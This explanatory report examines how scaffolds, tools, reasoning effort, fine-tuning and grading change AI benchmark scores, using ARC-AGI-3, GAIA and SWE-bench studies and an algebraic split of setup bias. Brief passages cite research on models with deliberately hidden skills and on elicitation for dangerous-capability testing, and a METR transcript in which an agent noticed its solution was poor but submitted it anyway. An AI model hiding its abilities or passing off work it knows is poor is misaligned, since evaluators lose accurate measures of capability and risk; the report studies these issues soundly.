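# Comparing AI models tested under different setups: scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and the direction of bias

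## What a score measures, and what a comparison is meant to show

AI developers, independent testers and governments compare models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Reports usually give little more than the model's name and its score. But the score also depends on the software the model acted through, the tools it had, how long it could work, whether anyone trained it further for the test, and how the grader marked its answers. These are all part of the *setup*, which is everything besides the model that affects a score. If two models are tested on the same benchmark under different setups, the gap between their scores reflects differences in both the models and the setups.

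On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the nonprofit ARC Prize published two very different scores for the model on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with a "Standard harness" and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter harness". The benchmark is a collection of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. A *harness*, also called a *scaffold*, is the software that runs a model as an agent: prompts, tools, memory, and a control loop that carries out the model's actions and returns the results.

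Astra played the same games under both harnesses, but the harnesses retained different amounts of information between moves. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and with it Astra carried forward only the visible notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the hidden reasoning behind earlier moves, and when the conversation grows long, it condenses the older part, which OpenAI calls compaction.

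Results from an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, show how much the setup can affect a score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes Sol's July run under the official harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each turn. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

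Astra's two headline figures differ in one more respect, the reasoning effort, a setting for how much a model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% comes from "max" and the 99.9% from "high". ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of effort. At every level the Provider Adapter run was the cheaper one, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 against $26,000 to $50,000, and it also scored higher:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
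|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at max to about 80 at low, so the adapter's effect varies widely even for this one model. The Standard scores also don't rise steadily with effort, since Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. Some of this unevenness may be chance, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run rather than an average. But chance is a poor explanation for such a large gap in all six rows.

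ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the like-for-like one, because a shared interface allows a "consistent, apples-to-apples comparison across providers". It reports the Provider Adapter figure separately, to measure how well a model does with the context management that its own maker designed for it. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the Provider Adapter figure of 99.9% and describes the benchmark as saturated. People compared that figure with Sol's older score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and "99.9% against 7.8%" was widely repeated. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects the error, admits that the site's own launch coverage had made it, and gives the correct comparison of Standard scores as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump.

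### The parts of a setup

The scaffold is only one part of a setup, though often the most noticeable. Each of the parts below can change a score while the model stays the same.

- Scaffold: by changing one instruction in a coding agent, so that it stopped and reported whenever it met difficulty, Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, raised mean ARC-AGI-3 scores by 1.37 to 7.29 points.
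- Tools: ARC Prize normally leaves code execution off, but in a separate trial with a code sandbox Astra wrote its own maze solver for one game and added a patrol model when moving guards appeared.
- Inference budget, meaning the tokens (the word fragments models read and write), time, money and attempts a model may use on a task: with the Standard harness, Astra gained 8 points between high and max effort.
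- Extra fine-tuning: a tester who holds a model's weights can train it on similar tasks before measuring it, and a tester who rents access to a rival model often cannot.
- Access route: the research organisation Epoch AI found that one cloud provider did not receive the correct reasoning setting for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, which then performed the same at all three levels.
- Refusals: a model that declines a question about a dangerous virus gets no marks for it, whether or not it knows the answer, so developers sometimes test a *helpful-only model*, a version trained not to refuse.
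- Grading: some benchmarks use a second language model to mark the answers, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of marker can have a sizable effect.

Even the list of questions can vary. When OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, it ran 477 of the 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. The parts are also not independent of each other. Rodionov's extra instruction raised token use along with the score, and his experiments do not separate the benefit of a better procedure from that of more computation.

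What counts as part of the model and what counts as part of the setup is partly a matter of convention. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models, but one could equally call them one model at two effort settings. Either convention works as long as the same one is used throughout a comparison.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability, by prompting, scaffolding, tools or fine-tuning. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) depends on it to judge whether a model is dangerous. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* explains that good elicitation keeps testers from underestimating what a model can do, which makes claims about risk thresholds more accurate. The *elicitation gap* is the best score a model could reach minus the score testers measured.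 For Sol on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, the gap under the official harness was at least 25 points, because changing two settings raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3%. The full gap could be larger, since nobody knows Sol's best possible score. *The Elicitation Game*, a paper that tests elicitation methods on models with deliberately hidden skills, points to numerous cases in which people drew unsuspected abilities out of a model, sometimes long after its release.

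*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it leaves out how the testers elicited them. That is perhaps too strong for easy tests. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and got averages between 74% and 80%, a spread it could not distinguish from noise. The conclusion is close to literally true for agents working over many steps, as on ARC-AGI-3.

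### Splitting the gap between two scores

Call the two models A and B and their setups a and b, and write S(A,a) for the score of model A in setup a. A is the model under assessment and B is the *comparator*, the model that serves as its yardstick. The published gap is S(A,a) − S(B,b). Adding and subtracting the score that B would get in A's setup leaves the total unchanged and splits it in two:

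S(A,a) − S(B,b) = [S(A,a) − S(B,a)] + [S(B,a) − S(B,b)]

The left bracket compares two models in one setup. The right bracket is the *setup bias*, the part of the measured difference that comes from the setups, and it compares one model's scores in both. The identity holds for any numbers. It is useful because it shows that a developer who has copied a rival's score from the rival's own report is missing the measurement S(B,a).

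Some invented scores show how it works.

| | Setup a | Setup b |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 |
| Model B | 58 | 66 |

Suppose each developer tests its own model in its own setup. Model A scores 70 in setup a and model B scores 66 in setup b, so A's published lead is 4 points. When both models are tested in the same setup, A leads by 12 in setup a and trails by 6 in setup b. B scores 58 in setup a, so the identity splits the published lead into (70 − 58) + (58 − 66), or 12 − 8. On this reading, A is much better than B, and the difference in setups reduced its published lead by two thirds.

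But one could just as well have gone through the score of A in B's setup:

S(A,a) − S(B,b) = [S(A,a) − S(A,b)] + [S(A,b) − S(B,b)]

Now the same 4 points come out as (70 − 60) + (60 − 66), or 10 − 6. By this calculation, A is the worse model and its setup put it ahead. Both calculations are correct, but they disagree because moving from setup b to setup a adds 10 points to A and takes 8 from B. This is called *scaffold-model interaction*, where a scaffold (or, more broadly, a setup) helps one model more than another, so changing it can change the ranking. If setup a had added 10 points to both models, B would have scored 48 in b, and A would have led by 12 by either calculation. An evaluator can average the two results, which credits 3 points to the model and 1 to the setup, but A does not lead by 3 in any setup in the table.

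Hardy and colleagues make the same point using measurement theory. A scaffold that changes every model's score by the same amount does not affect a comparison, but only if all the models use it. If some models gain more than others from a particular scaffold, that advantage affects the comparison even when they all use it, and a different shared scaffold would have produced a different gap.

The comparison that TNW corrected illustrates the identity. Astra's 99.9% is 92.1 points above Sol's 7.8%. Using Astra's Standard score of 62.7% as the intermediate step attributes 37.2 of those points to the change of harness (along with the step from max to high effort) and 54.9 to the change of model. The other route requires Sol's score with the Provider Adapter harness on the same games, ARC Prize's Semi-Private set, which the foundation keeps unpublished for testing frontier models. The closest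 figure is OpenAI's 38.3%, but it comes from the public games and OpenAI's own version of the harness. The 54.9 points are therefore Astra's lead over Sol under the Standard harness, and it is unclear whether that lead would be larger or smaller with both models on the adapter.

### What the comparison is for

The right number to use depends on the question. People who compare models may be asking at least four questions: which model is better under one common setup, which can do more under its own best setup, which product works better as sold, and what an attacker could get out of each model. In the invented table, A wins by 12, loses by 6 or wins by 4, and each result is correct for a different question.

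To learn which model is better, all else equal, a tester runs both in one setup, with the same scaffold, tools, budget and marking. For agents, Epoch AI considers a standardised scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough, and it warns that customising the scaffold for each model makes direct comparison difficult. ARC Prize takes the same approach with its Standard harness. The result still applies only to the setup used, as the invented 12 and −6 show, and a shared setup can still favour one model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered Claude. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that general-purpose settings open to all customers are acceptable, but harnesses custom-made for the benchmark are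 not. He granted that using different settings for different providers creates "a potential parity issue", and accepted it so long as testers report the settings and the cost.

In that dispute, OpenAI advised comparing models using the settings from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, because they best match real use. This is good advice for somebody choosing a product, but it doesn't serve ARC Prize's purpose, which is to credit the model only with what it does itself.

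To measure the most each model can do, testers need to give each one the best setup anyone can build for it. For this purpose, Epoch AI recommends leading products such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over a standard scaffold. Equal treatment then means equal effort at elicitation, which is harder to verify than the use of an identical script. If both models score 10 points below their best, the measured gap between them is still correct, but if one scores 5 points below and the other 20, the gap is off by 15 points. Testers can also build the answers into the scaffold. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a known environment with a hand-crafted harness and 0% in an unfamiliar one. A better setup can also erase a model's lead. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra leads Claude Opus 5 by 62.7% to 30.2% with the Standard harness, but TNW reports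 that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. If that result holds on the same games, the two models differ little at their best, and ARC-AGI-3 can no longer show which one can do more.

A buyer needs to know how each model performs in the product the seller offers, at the available effort levels and prices and with refusals left in, rather than in the best setup anyone could build. A scaffold that happens to suit its model is then part of what the buyer pays for. Hardy and colleagues treat compatibility between model and scaffold as signal for someone choosing a system to deploy and as error for someone ranking the underlying models. They estimated how well rankings would carry over to new conditions on 22 agent benchmarks, using a coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. It lay between 0.935 and 0.994 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, and between 0.148 and 0.841 for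 the underlying models. A leaderboard can therefore be an excellent guide to which system to buy but a weak guide to which model is better. The contrast is large, although the lower range is uncertain because many of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds.

Product comparisons sometimes include scores from configurations that customers can't buy. OpenAI's launch post for Astra at one point raised Sol's ExploitBench result from 5.5% to 11.5%, and according to TNW, the higher score came from a reasoning level that isn't commercially available in Sol. That score might have been informative about Sol's limits, but it was no use to a customer.

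When a test is meant to show what an attacker could do with a model, its setup should depend on what the attacker could obtain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces the relevant passage of OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI commits to testing with the highest-capability system settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time. It says testers should adapt these measures to the expected access, for example by fine-tuning a model if its weights will be released. It can therefore be right to test two models under different setups, because an attacker can retrain a model whose weights are public but may be unable to retrain one that stays on its developer's servers. Using the same setup for both would make the comparison fair but give a misleading picture of the danger.

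Weak elicitation also does the most harm when the question is what an attacker could do with a model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on the score particular models will achieve, and adds that how well elicitation works is a "messy empirical question". OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound. A developer therefore needs an upper bound but has measured only a lower one. Comparing two models is harder still, because the order of their lower bounds does not fix the order of their upper bounds. A model that scores 40 in testing may be more useful to an attacker than one that scores 50. Any argument about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models already make possible, has to estimate the upper bound for both the new model and the comparator.

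## How much the scaffold changes the result

To isolate the effect of a scaffold, a tester changes the software around the model and keeps the model, tasks and grading the same. Results from many such experiments range from no detectable difference to a gap of 28 percentage points in one model's score. They differ partly because "changing the scaffold" can mean adding a planning step in one experiment and replacing half the tools in another.

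### How common scaffolds work

ReAct (from "reasoning" and "acting") is little more than the basic control loop. The model receives the task and a list of tools. It then reasons, takes one action and gets the result, repeating these steps until it submits an answer or reaches a limit.

Triframe is a scaffold from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Before every action, Triframe calls the model in three roles. An advisor suggests a strategy, several actors in parallel each propose an action, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated proposal. Each step therefore takes many model calls, compared with one in ReAct.

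In a planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a full plan without any tools. A second call, with a fresh prompt, then receives the plan and works through it with tools. The work never returns to the planner, so a bad plan can ruin the whole attempt. In a planner-actor-rater scaffold, a rater checks the answer, and the planner revises the plan if the rater rejects it.

According to METR, OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex, is a simple loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, also has a simple main loop, but it can start subagents (further model calls with their own conversation) to search code or plan next steps. Both agents have much longer prompts than ReAct or Triframe, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

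Two other scaffolds recur in the coding studies, and *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) describes both. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and an attempt ends when the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in. OpenCode is an open-source product closer to Claude Code. It has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, and it automatically compacts long conversations.

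Adding components to a scaffold doesn't always raise the score. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one component at a time to mini-SWE-agent and tested each version on 200 tasks that require writing a whole program rather than repairing one. Structured file tools and subagents with a specific job, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, gave the most consistent gains. General-purpose subagents and compression of the conversation could lower the score. The best combination raised the scores of two strong models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by 7.4 and 6.2 points over plain mini-SWE-agent.

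### Three scaffolds on GAIA

The 28-point gap comes from Starace (2026), *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA is a set of questions that require a general assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. Starace, an independent researcher, registered his predictions in advance and ran five models with three scaffolds: ReAct, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor. He used 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each.

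A software defect ended 314 runs early, all of them with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Anthropic's servers had begun to return an error code that Anthropic's own software development kit could not read. Starace therefore reports the scores twice. In the table of Level 2 accuracy below, the first figure in a pair counts the lost runs as failures and the second excludes them.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap in points |
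|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% / 50.7% | 22.5% / 24.5% | 20 / 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% / 74.4% | 59.7% / 71.0% | 10 / 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% / 83.7% | 65.5% / 82.4% | 14 / 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

For Opus, the largest gap is 14 points if the lost runs count as failures and 28 if they are excluded. Counting them as failures is surely too harsh, since the defect had nothing to do with the scaffold. But excluding them assumes that Opus would have succeeded as often on those runs as on the rest. Starace traces the defect to runs in which the testing software had already trimmed earlier steps to save space, and long runs probably come from harder questions. If so, 28 is somewhat too high, and the true gap lies between the two figures.

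The difference in tools is a more serious problem for the headline number. ReAct ran with a web browser that the model had to navigate page by page, while the two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges this limitation and says the clean comparison is between planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor, which share the same tools. Opus's scores with those two scaffolds differ by 4 points if the lost runs are counted and by about 1 if they are not, and neither difference is distinguishable from chance. Most of the 28 points could therefore come from the browser, but we can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the loop in this experiment.

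The same clean comparison is the study's best evidence that the loop itself affects scores. With tools, questions and attempts all equal, switching from planner-actor-rater to planner-then-executor lowered Haiku's Level 2 score by 20 points and raised Gemini's by 11. Both differences are well outside the margin of error, and Gemini lost no runs to the defect. Gemini leads Haiku by 64 points when both use planner-then-executor and by 33 when both use planner-actor-rater, or 25 with the lost runs removed.

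The ranking of two leading models may also depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 leads Opus by 21 points in ReAct. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, it leads by 8 if the lost runs count as failures and trails by 6 if they don't.

The planning scaffolds did better than ReAct with fewer tool calls. At Level 2, models averaged 22 calls per attempt in ReAct, 9 in planner-actor-rater and 6 in planner-then-executor.

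Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level are incomplete, and all the incomplete ones use Claude models. Reasoning was turned off for every model because its cost was hard to predict, although the registered plan had it on. A written plan may partly replace hidden reasoning, so the scaffolds might matter less with reasoning on, which is how people normally run these models. The "largest gap" is the best of three scores minus the worst, so chance alone would make it greater than zero. For GPT-5.5, no two scaffolds differ by more than chance could explain.

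### Coding agents and the size of a rerun

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold changes the score by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential part of a tester's setup for such a benchmark, but adds that the company serving the model can matter even more. Using the benchmark's public leaderboard, Hu and colleagues calculate that one model's score differs by 19.4 points between its best and worst scaffolds. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of 77 everyday digital tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32% of the tasks in the Codex scaffold, 22% in Goose, 21% in Pi and 13% in Qwen Code.

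Figures like these can mislead because "up to" gives the largest of several differences, which is usually the one most inflated by chance. They can also come from very small samples. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model's score on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, varied by as much as 26.7 points across four scaffolds. That difference is 4 tasks out of 15, with one attempt at each.

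Liu and Han ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified through Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then reran each model in an unchanged scaffold to measure how much results varied between identical runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold changed the outcome, from pass to fail or the reverse, on a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning with the same scaffold also changed 13%.

Liu and Han also ran four of the models on 445 of the remaining tasks, enough to limit how large the small differences could be. Eight of the twelve differences between two scaffolds on the same model were within 5 points after allowing for error. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, although Claude Code sends the most text with each step and mini-SWE-agent the least. But such averages can hide large effects in particular pairs, and Liu and Han found two such effects.

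With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. The model's replies often hit the output length limit, and OpenCode does not prompt the model to continue when that happens. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode passed 27 of 45 in both runs while mini-SWE-agent passed 21 and 20, a lead of 14 points for OpenCode. Testing OpenCode with only one of these models would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about how it performs with the other.

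The first of those gaps looks more like a compatibility fault than a difference in how well the scaffolds organise an agent, and such faults can change scores enormously. Liu and Han cite Claw-SWE-Bench, in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 points across five scaffolds. One of those scaffolds scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with the full one. Part of a published scaffold effect can therefore reflect how carefully someone connected the scaffold to the benchmark.

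Liu and Han estimate that a test with 45 tasks detects a true gap of a dozen points only about half the time, and that one with 445 tasks detects a gap of about 5 points four times in five. They also cite ten runs of one unchanged setup on SWE-bench Verified whose scores varied by up to 6 points. Epoch AI's differences of 11 and 15 points are larger than that, so chance is unlikely to fully explain them. A 2-point gain in a product announcement could be due to chance.

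Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different numbers of tokens. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models through Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 command-line tasks. Pass rates within a model differed by 0 to 8 points, mostly within the range of chance, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. A tight token limit might have made the pass rates differ more.

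### The makers' scaffolds against general ones

In February 2026, METR tested whether general scaffolds understate a model's ability compared with Codex and Claude Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic have put far more work into. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR had already measured Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, both general scaffolds, so it measured Opus again in Claude Code and GPT-5 again in Codex.

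METR used a bootstrap to check whether the differences could be due to chance. It repeatedly drew a new set of tasks at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the results each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Codex, if anything, did worse than Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant.

METR considered whether token limits had held back the results for Claude Code and Codex. Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. Opus in Claude Code still seemed to be improving as it neared its limit, so METR repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed. METR does not report repeating the measurement for GPT-5 in Codex with a larger budget.

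The transcripts suggest why the products gained so little. People normally use them in conversation, but METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, as if a user were present. In one run, Opus in Claude Code noticed at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR also calls its adaptation of the two products "rough around the edges" and thinks better prompting could improve them moderately.

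The result is good evidence against a dramatic advantage for the products on these tasks, and weaker evidence that they have no advantage. For example, METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 for coding, would more than double GPT-5's time horizon in Codex. A smaller gain could still change which of two models scores higher.

METR says in a footnote that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe in preliminary measurements. So METR compared each maker's product with the better of two general scaffolds for that model. If it had used the same general scaffold for both models, one of them would have been tested with the scaffold that suited it less.

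These preferences do not seem to be properties of the model families themselves. Starace loosely based his planner-actor-rater scaffold on Triframe, but in his tests Opus gained from it and GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing. The two studies used different models, tasks and tools, and Starace's scaffold reviews finished answers, while Triframe votes on single actions. Any of these differences could explain the reversal, so nobody should pick a scaffold for Claude based on a result from another benchmark.

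*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) evaluates agents for penetration testing, in which the agent tries to break into a system with permission. In two passes with GPT-5, the model solved 70 challenges each time in Codex, against 57 and 54 in OpenCode and 58 and 46 in Pi. Codex also cost about 2.3 times as much per pass, because the other two stopped earlier on many of the challenges they failed. Its advantage is real as a measure of what GPT-5 can do in each product, but it comes at least partly from a larger effort.

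### Whether the model or the scaffold matters more

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the variation in scores comes from models and how much from scaffolds. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT FutureTech conclude in *Just a Wrapper?* that scaffolds explain more of it than models do. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' accuracy and cost on benchmarks from web browsing to scientific coding. Their data cover 18 models, usually tested with both a benchmark-specific scaffold and a general one.

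The benchmark and the price of the run alone accounted for about 52% of the variation in accuracy. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model. In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price.

By contrast, Rodionov reports that in Exgentic, a comparison by Bandel and colleagues, the choice of model explained more of the variation in closed models' overall performance than the choice of scaffold, although the scaffold still mattered for a given model. Exgentic, which Rodionov's own work builds on, tested general-purpose agents on a range of benchmarks without adapting them to any one.

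Other studies measure the range from the best to the worst model with scaffolds held equal, and compare it with the range from the best to the worst scaffold with models held equal. The figures below for Claw-SWE-Bench come from *Doc2Harness* (2026), and those for the Agents' Last Exam benchmark come from Liu and Han. The last row comes from *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which gives estimates for eight models and four scaffolds across many benchmarks.

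| Data | Range across models | Range across scaffolds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claw-SWE-Bench | 29.4 points | 27.4 points | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified leaderboard | 22.8 points | 19.4 points | 1.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 16.8 points | 4.9 points | 3.4 |
| Harbor-Index | 0.451 score units | 0.087 score units | 5.2 |

The ratios run from near equality to five to one, and none is the single right answer because each range depends on which models and scaffolds the researchers included. One very weak model widens the range in the first column, and one badly connected scaffold widens the range in the second. More entries also tend to widen a range, and Agents' Last Exam compares twelve models but only five scaffolds.

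How much the scaffold changes the result also depends on which scaffolds are compared. Gundlach and colleagues compared specialised scaffolds with one general scaffold, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, and they note that their results are relative to that baseline. Exgentic has no scaffolds made for a single benchmark, so its scaffolds could be expected to differ less. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) compares only two fairly similar designs, ReAct and an agent that calls structured tools. They performed about equally on its scientific tasks, and success depended mainly on the base model.

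Price explains another part of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues ask what explains performance for a given amount of money. Strong models tend to cost more, so controlling for price removes some of the difference that would otherwise be attributed to the model. Their finding is useful to somebody with a fixed budget, but it does not show that scaffolds affect accuracy more than models do when cost doesn't matter. The group calls its post a first pass and says that Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under the group's guidelines.

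The size of the effect also depends on how outcomes are measured. Gundlach and colleagues transform accuracy so that a rise from 94% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%, whereas most steps count equally in the table's ranges. Hardy and colleagues analyse individual outcomes rather than averages. They attribute about a third of all variation to task difficulty and about a quarter to the benchmark, which leaves much less for models and scaffolds to explain.

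A more basic problem is that changing the setup can have a small average effect even when it has a large effect on each model. In the previous section's invented example, model A scored 70 in setup a and 60 in setup b, while model B scored 58 and 66. Averaged over the models, the setups score 64 and 63, a difference of 1 point. Averaged over the setups, the models score 65 and 62, a difference of 3 points. By the method of ranges, the model matters three times as much as the setup, yet changing the setup reverses the ranking. The Harbor-Index estimate has this weakness because its equation gives each scaffold one effect for all models. A ratio of 5.2 is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular comparison of two models is reliable.

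A scaffold can even remove the differences between models' scores. Zhang and colleagues examined ComtradeBench, a test in which an agent collects trade records from an unreliable data service. The original scaffold itself retried failed requests, fetched every page, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Claude and Kimi both scored 97.5, and a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The grading also checked only the form of the answer, not its content. To separate the models, the researchers had to both give them the scaffold's decisions to make and grade the records against the truth. Eight models then scored between 0 and 0.974.

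### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

If capable models can plan, correct themselves and build their own tools, the scaffold should affect their results less. Its effect would then shrink with each generation of models, and testers could worry less about it with the strongest ones.

Some evidence supports Epoch AI's claim that scaffolds matter especially for weaker models. Epoch AI itself reports a larger effect for Kimi K2 Thinking than for GPT-5. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, Hu and colleagues find that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 13.6 points higher with OpenHands than with mini-SWE-agent, while a stronger model scores only 5.5 points higher. In Liu and Han's larger set, the biggest gap between scaffolds was 9 points for Qwen3.8-27B and 2 for Claude Opus 5.5.

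But Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of those tasks, so no scaffold could have added much. Attempts still failed about 40% more often in mini-SWE-agent (about 7%) than in Claude Code (about 5%). A strong model will look robust on an easy test, however much it actually depends on the scaffold.

Starace registered the prediction that stronger models would show smaller gaps, but it did not hold in general. With the lost runs removed, the gaps for Haiku, Sonnet and Opus fall from 25 to 13 to 3 points at Level 1, but are 26, 22 and 28 points at Level 2. He offers two explanations, and his data are not enough to separate them. Hard tasks may demand more from the scaffold when the model is capable, or the Level 1 questions may be so easy for Opus that its scores have no room to vary. Under either explanation, the different tools in ReAct may account for part or even most of Opus's gap at Level 2.

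The question is also somewhat circular. GPT-5.5 had the smallest gap at Level 2 and the highest score in ReAct, so it looks like a strong model that needs little help. Opus scored 21 points lower in ReAct and gained much more from planning. Whether Opus counts as a weaker model with a large gap or an equally strong one whose ReAct baseline understates its ability depends on the scaffold used to rank them.

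Hu and colleagues found that the type of task can determine whether weaker or stronger models gain more from a complex scaffold. They tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models, without hidden reasoning, in mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode. On software repair, OpenCode mostly helped the weaker models. On open-ended work, such as writing a whole program, it helped the stronger ones, because only sufficiently capable models could use its extra features reliably.

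The scaffold's measured effect can even depend on how success is defined for the same runs. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tests ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, and correlates each model's average score with how much its success rate varies between scaffolds. If success means a score of at least 0.8, the correlation is −0.73, so models with higher average scores vary less. The correlation is +0.16 when success requires full credit, which is indistinguishable from zero with only ten models. GPT Sol's average score hardly changes between scaffolds (a standard deviation of 1.9 points), but its rate of full credit differs by 9 points between the best scaffold and the worst.

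Direct help also still improves results on recent models. Rodionov's general-purpose agent did worse on ARC-AGI-3 than one organised specifically for those games, including with GPT-5.6 Sol, although the specialised agent received no extra rules or solutions. Just having a script decide when to restart a lost game closed about 34% to 60% of the gap, even though the general agent already knew how to restart.

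These results support the claim for software repair tasks like SWE-bench's, but they give no good reason to extend it to hard or open-ended tasks. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities mostly involve hard tasks, so testers running them cannot assume that a strong model will make up for a poor scaffold.

### Models trained inside their maker's scaffold

Testers often put two models into the same scaffold to treat them equally. The comparison is less fair if one of the models was trained in that scaffold or a similar one. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever led to success. If the attempts run inside Claude Code, the model gets practice with Claude Code's tools, its format for editing files, its to-do lists and its way of shortening long conversations. The model will learn general programming skills, but also skills specific to Claude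 Code that are of little use in another scaffold.

It is still conjecture that Anthropic or OpenAI gains much from developing a model and its scaffold together. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude, and that outsiders cannot do the same. They found that Claude models performed exceptionally well in Claude Code on one benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard. They say their analysis does not show that joint training is the reason, but they cannot rule it out.

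The most direct evidence comes from an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), cited by Liu and Han. Models fine-tuned on recorded runs from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while the same kind of models without that training varied far less. Training can therefore make a model dependent on a scaffold, but the experiment doesn't establish how dependent commercial models are, since their developers may well train them in many scaffolds.

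A scaffold can also suit its maker's model without joint training, because the engineers designed it with that model in mind. *kw-bench* (2026) shows how design choices that help the maker's model can cause problems with another developer's model. Claude Code turned PDF pages into images, which relies on Claude's ability to read them, and every image stayed in the conversation and was sent to the model again on each later call. In total, Claude Code returned 6.8 million characters of tool output to the model, against about 0.3 million in OpenCode. Codex offered editing and search tools in a format that the test's connection to the model could not call, and it applied a default limit on conversation length because it did not recognise the model.

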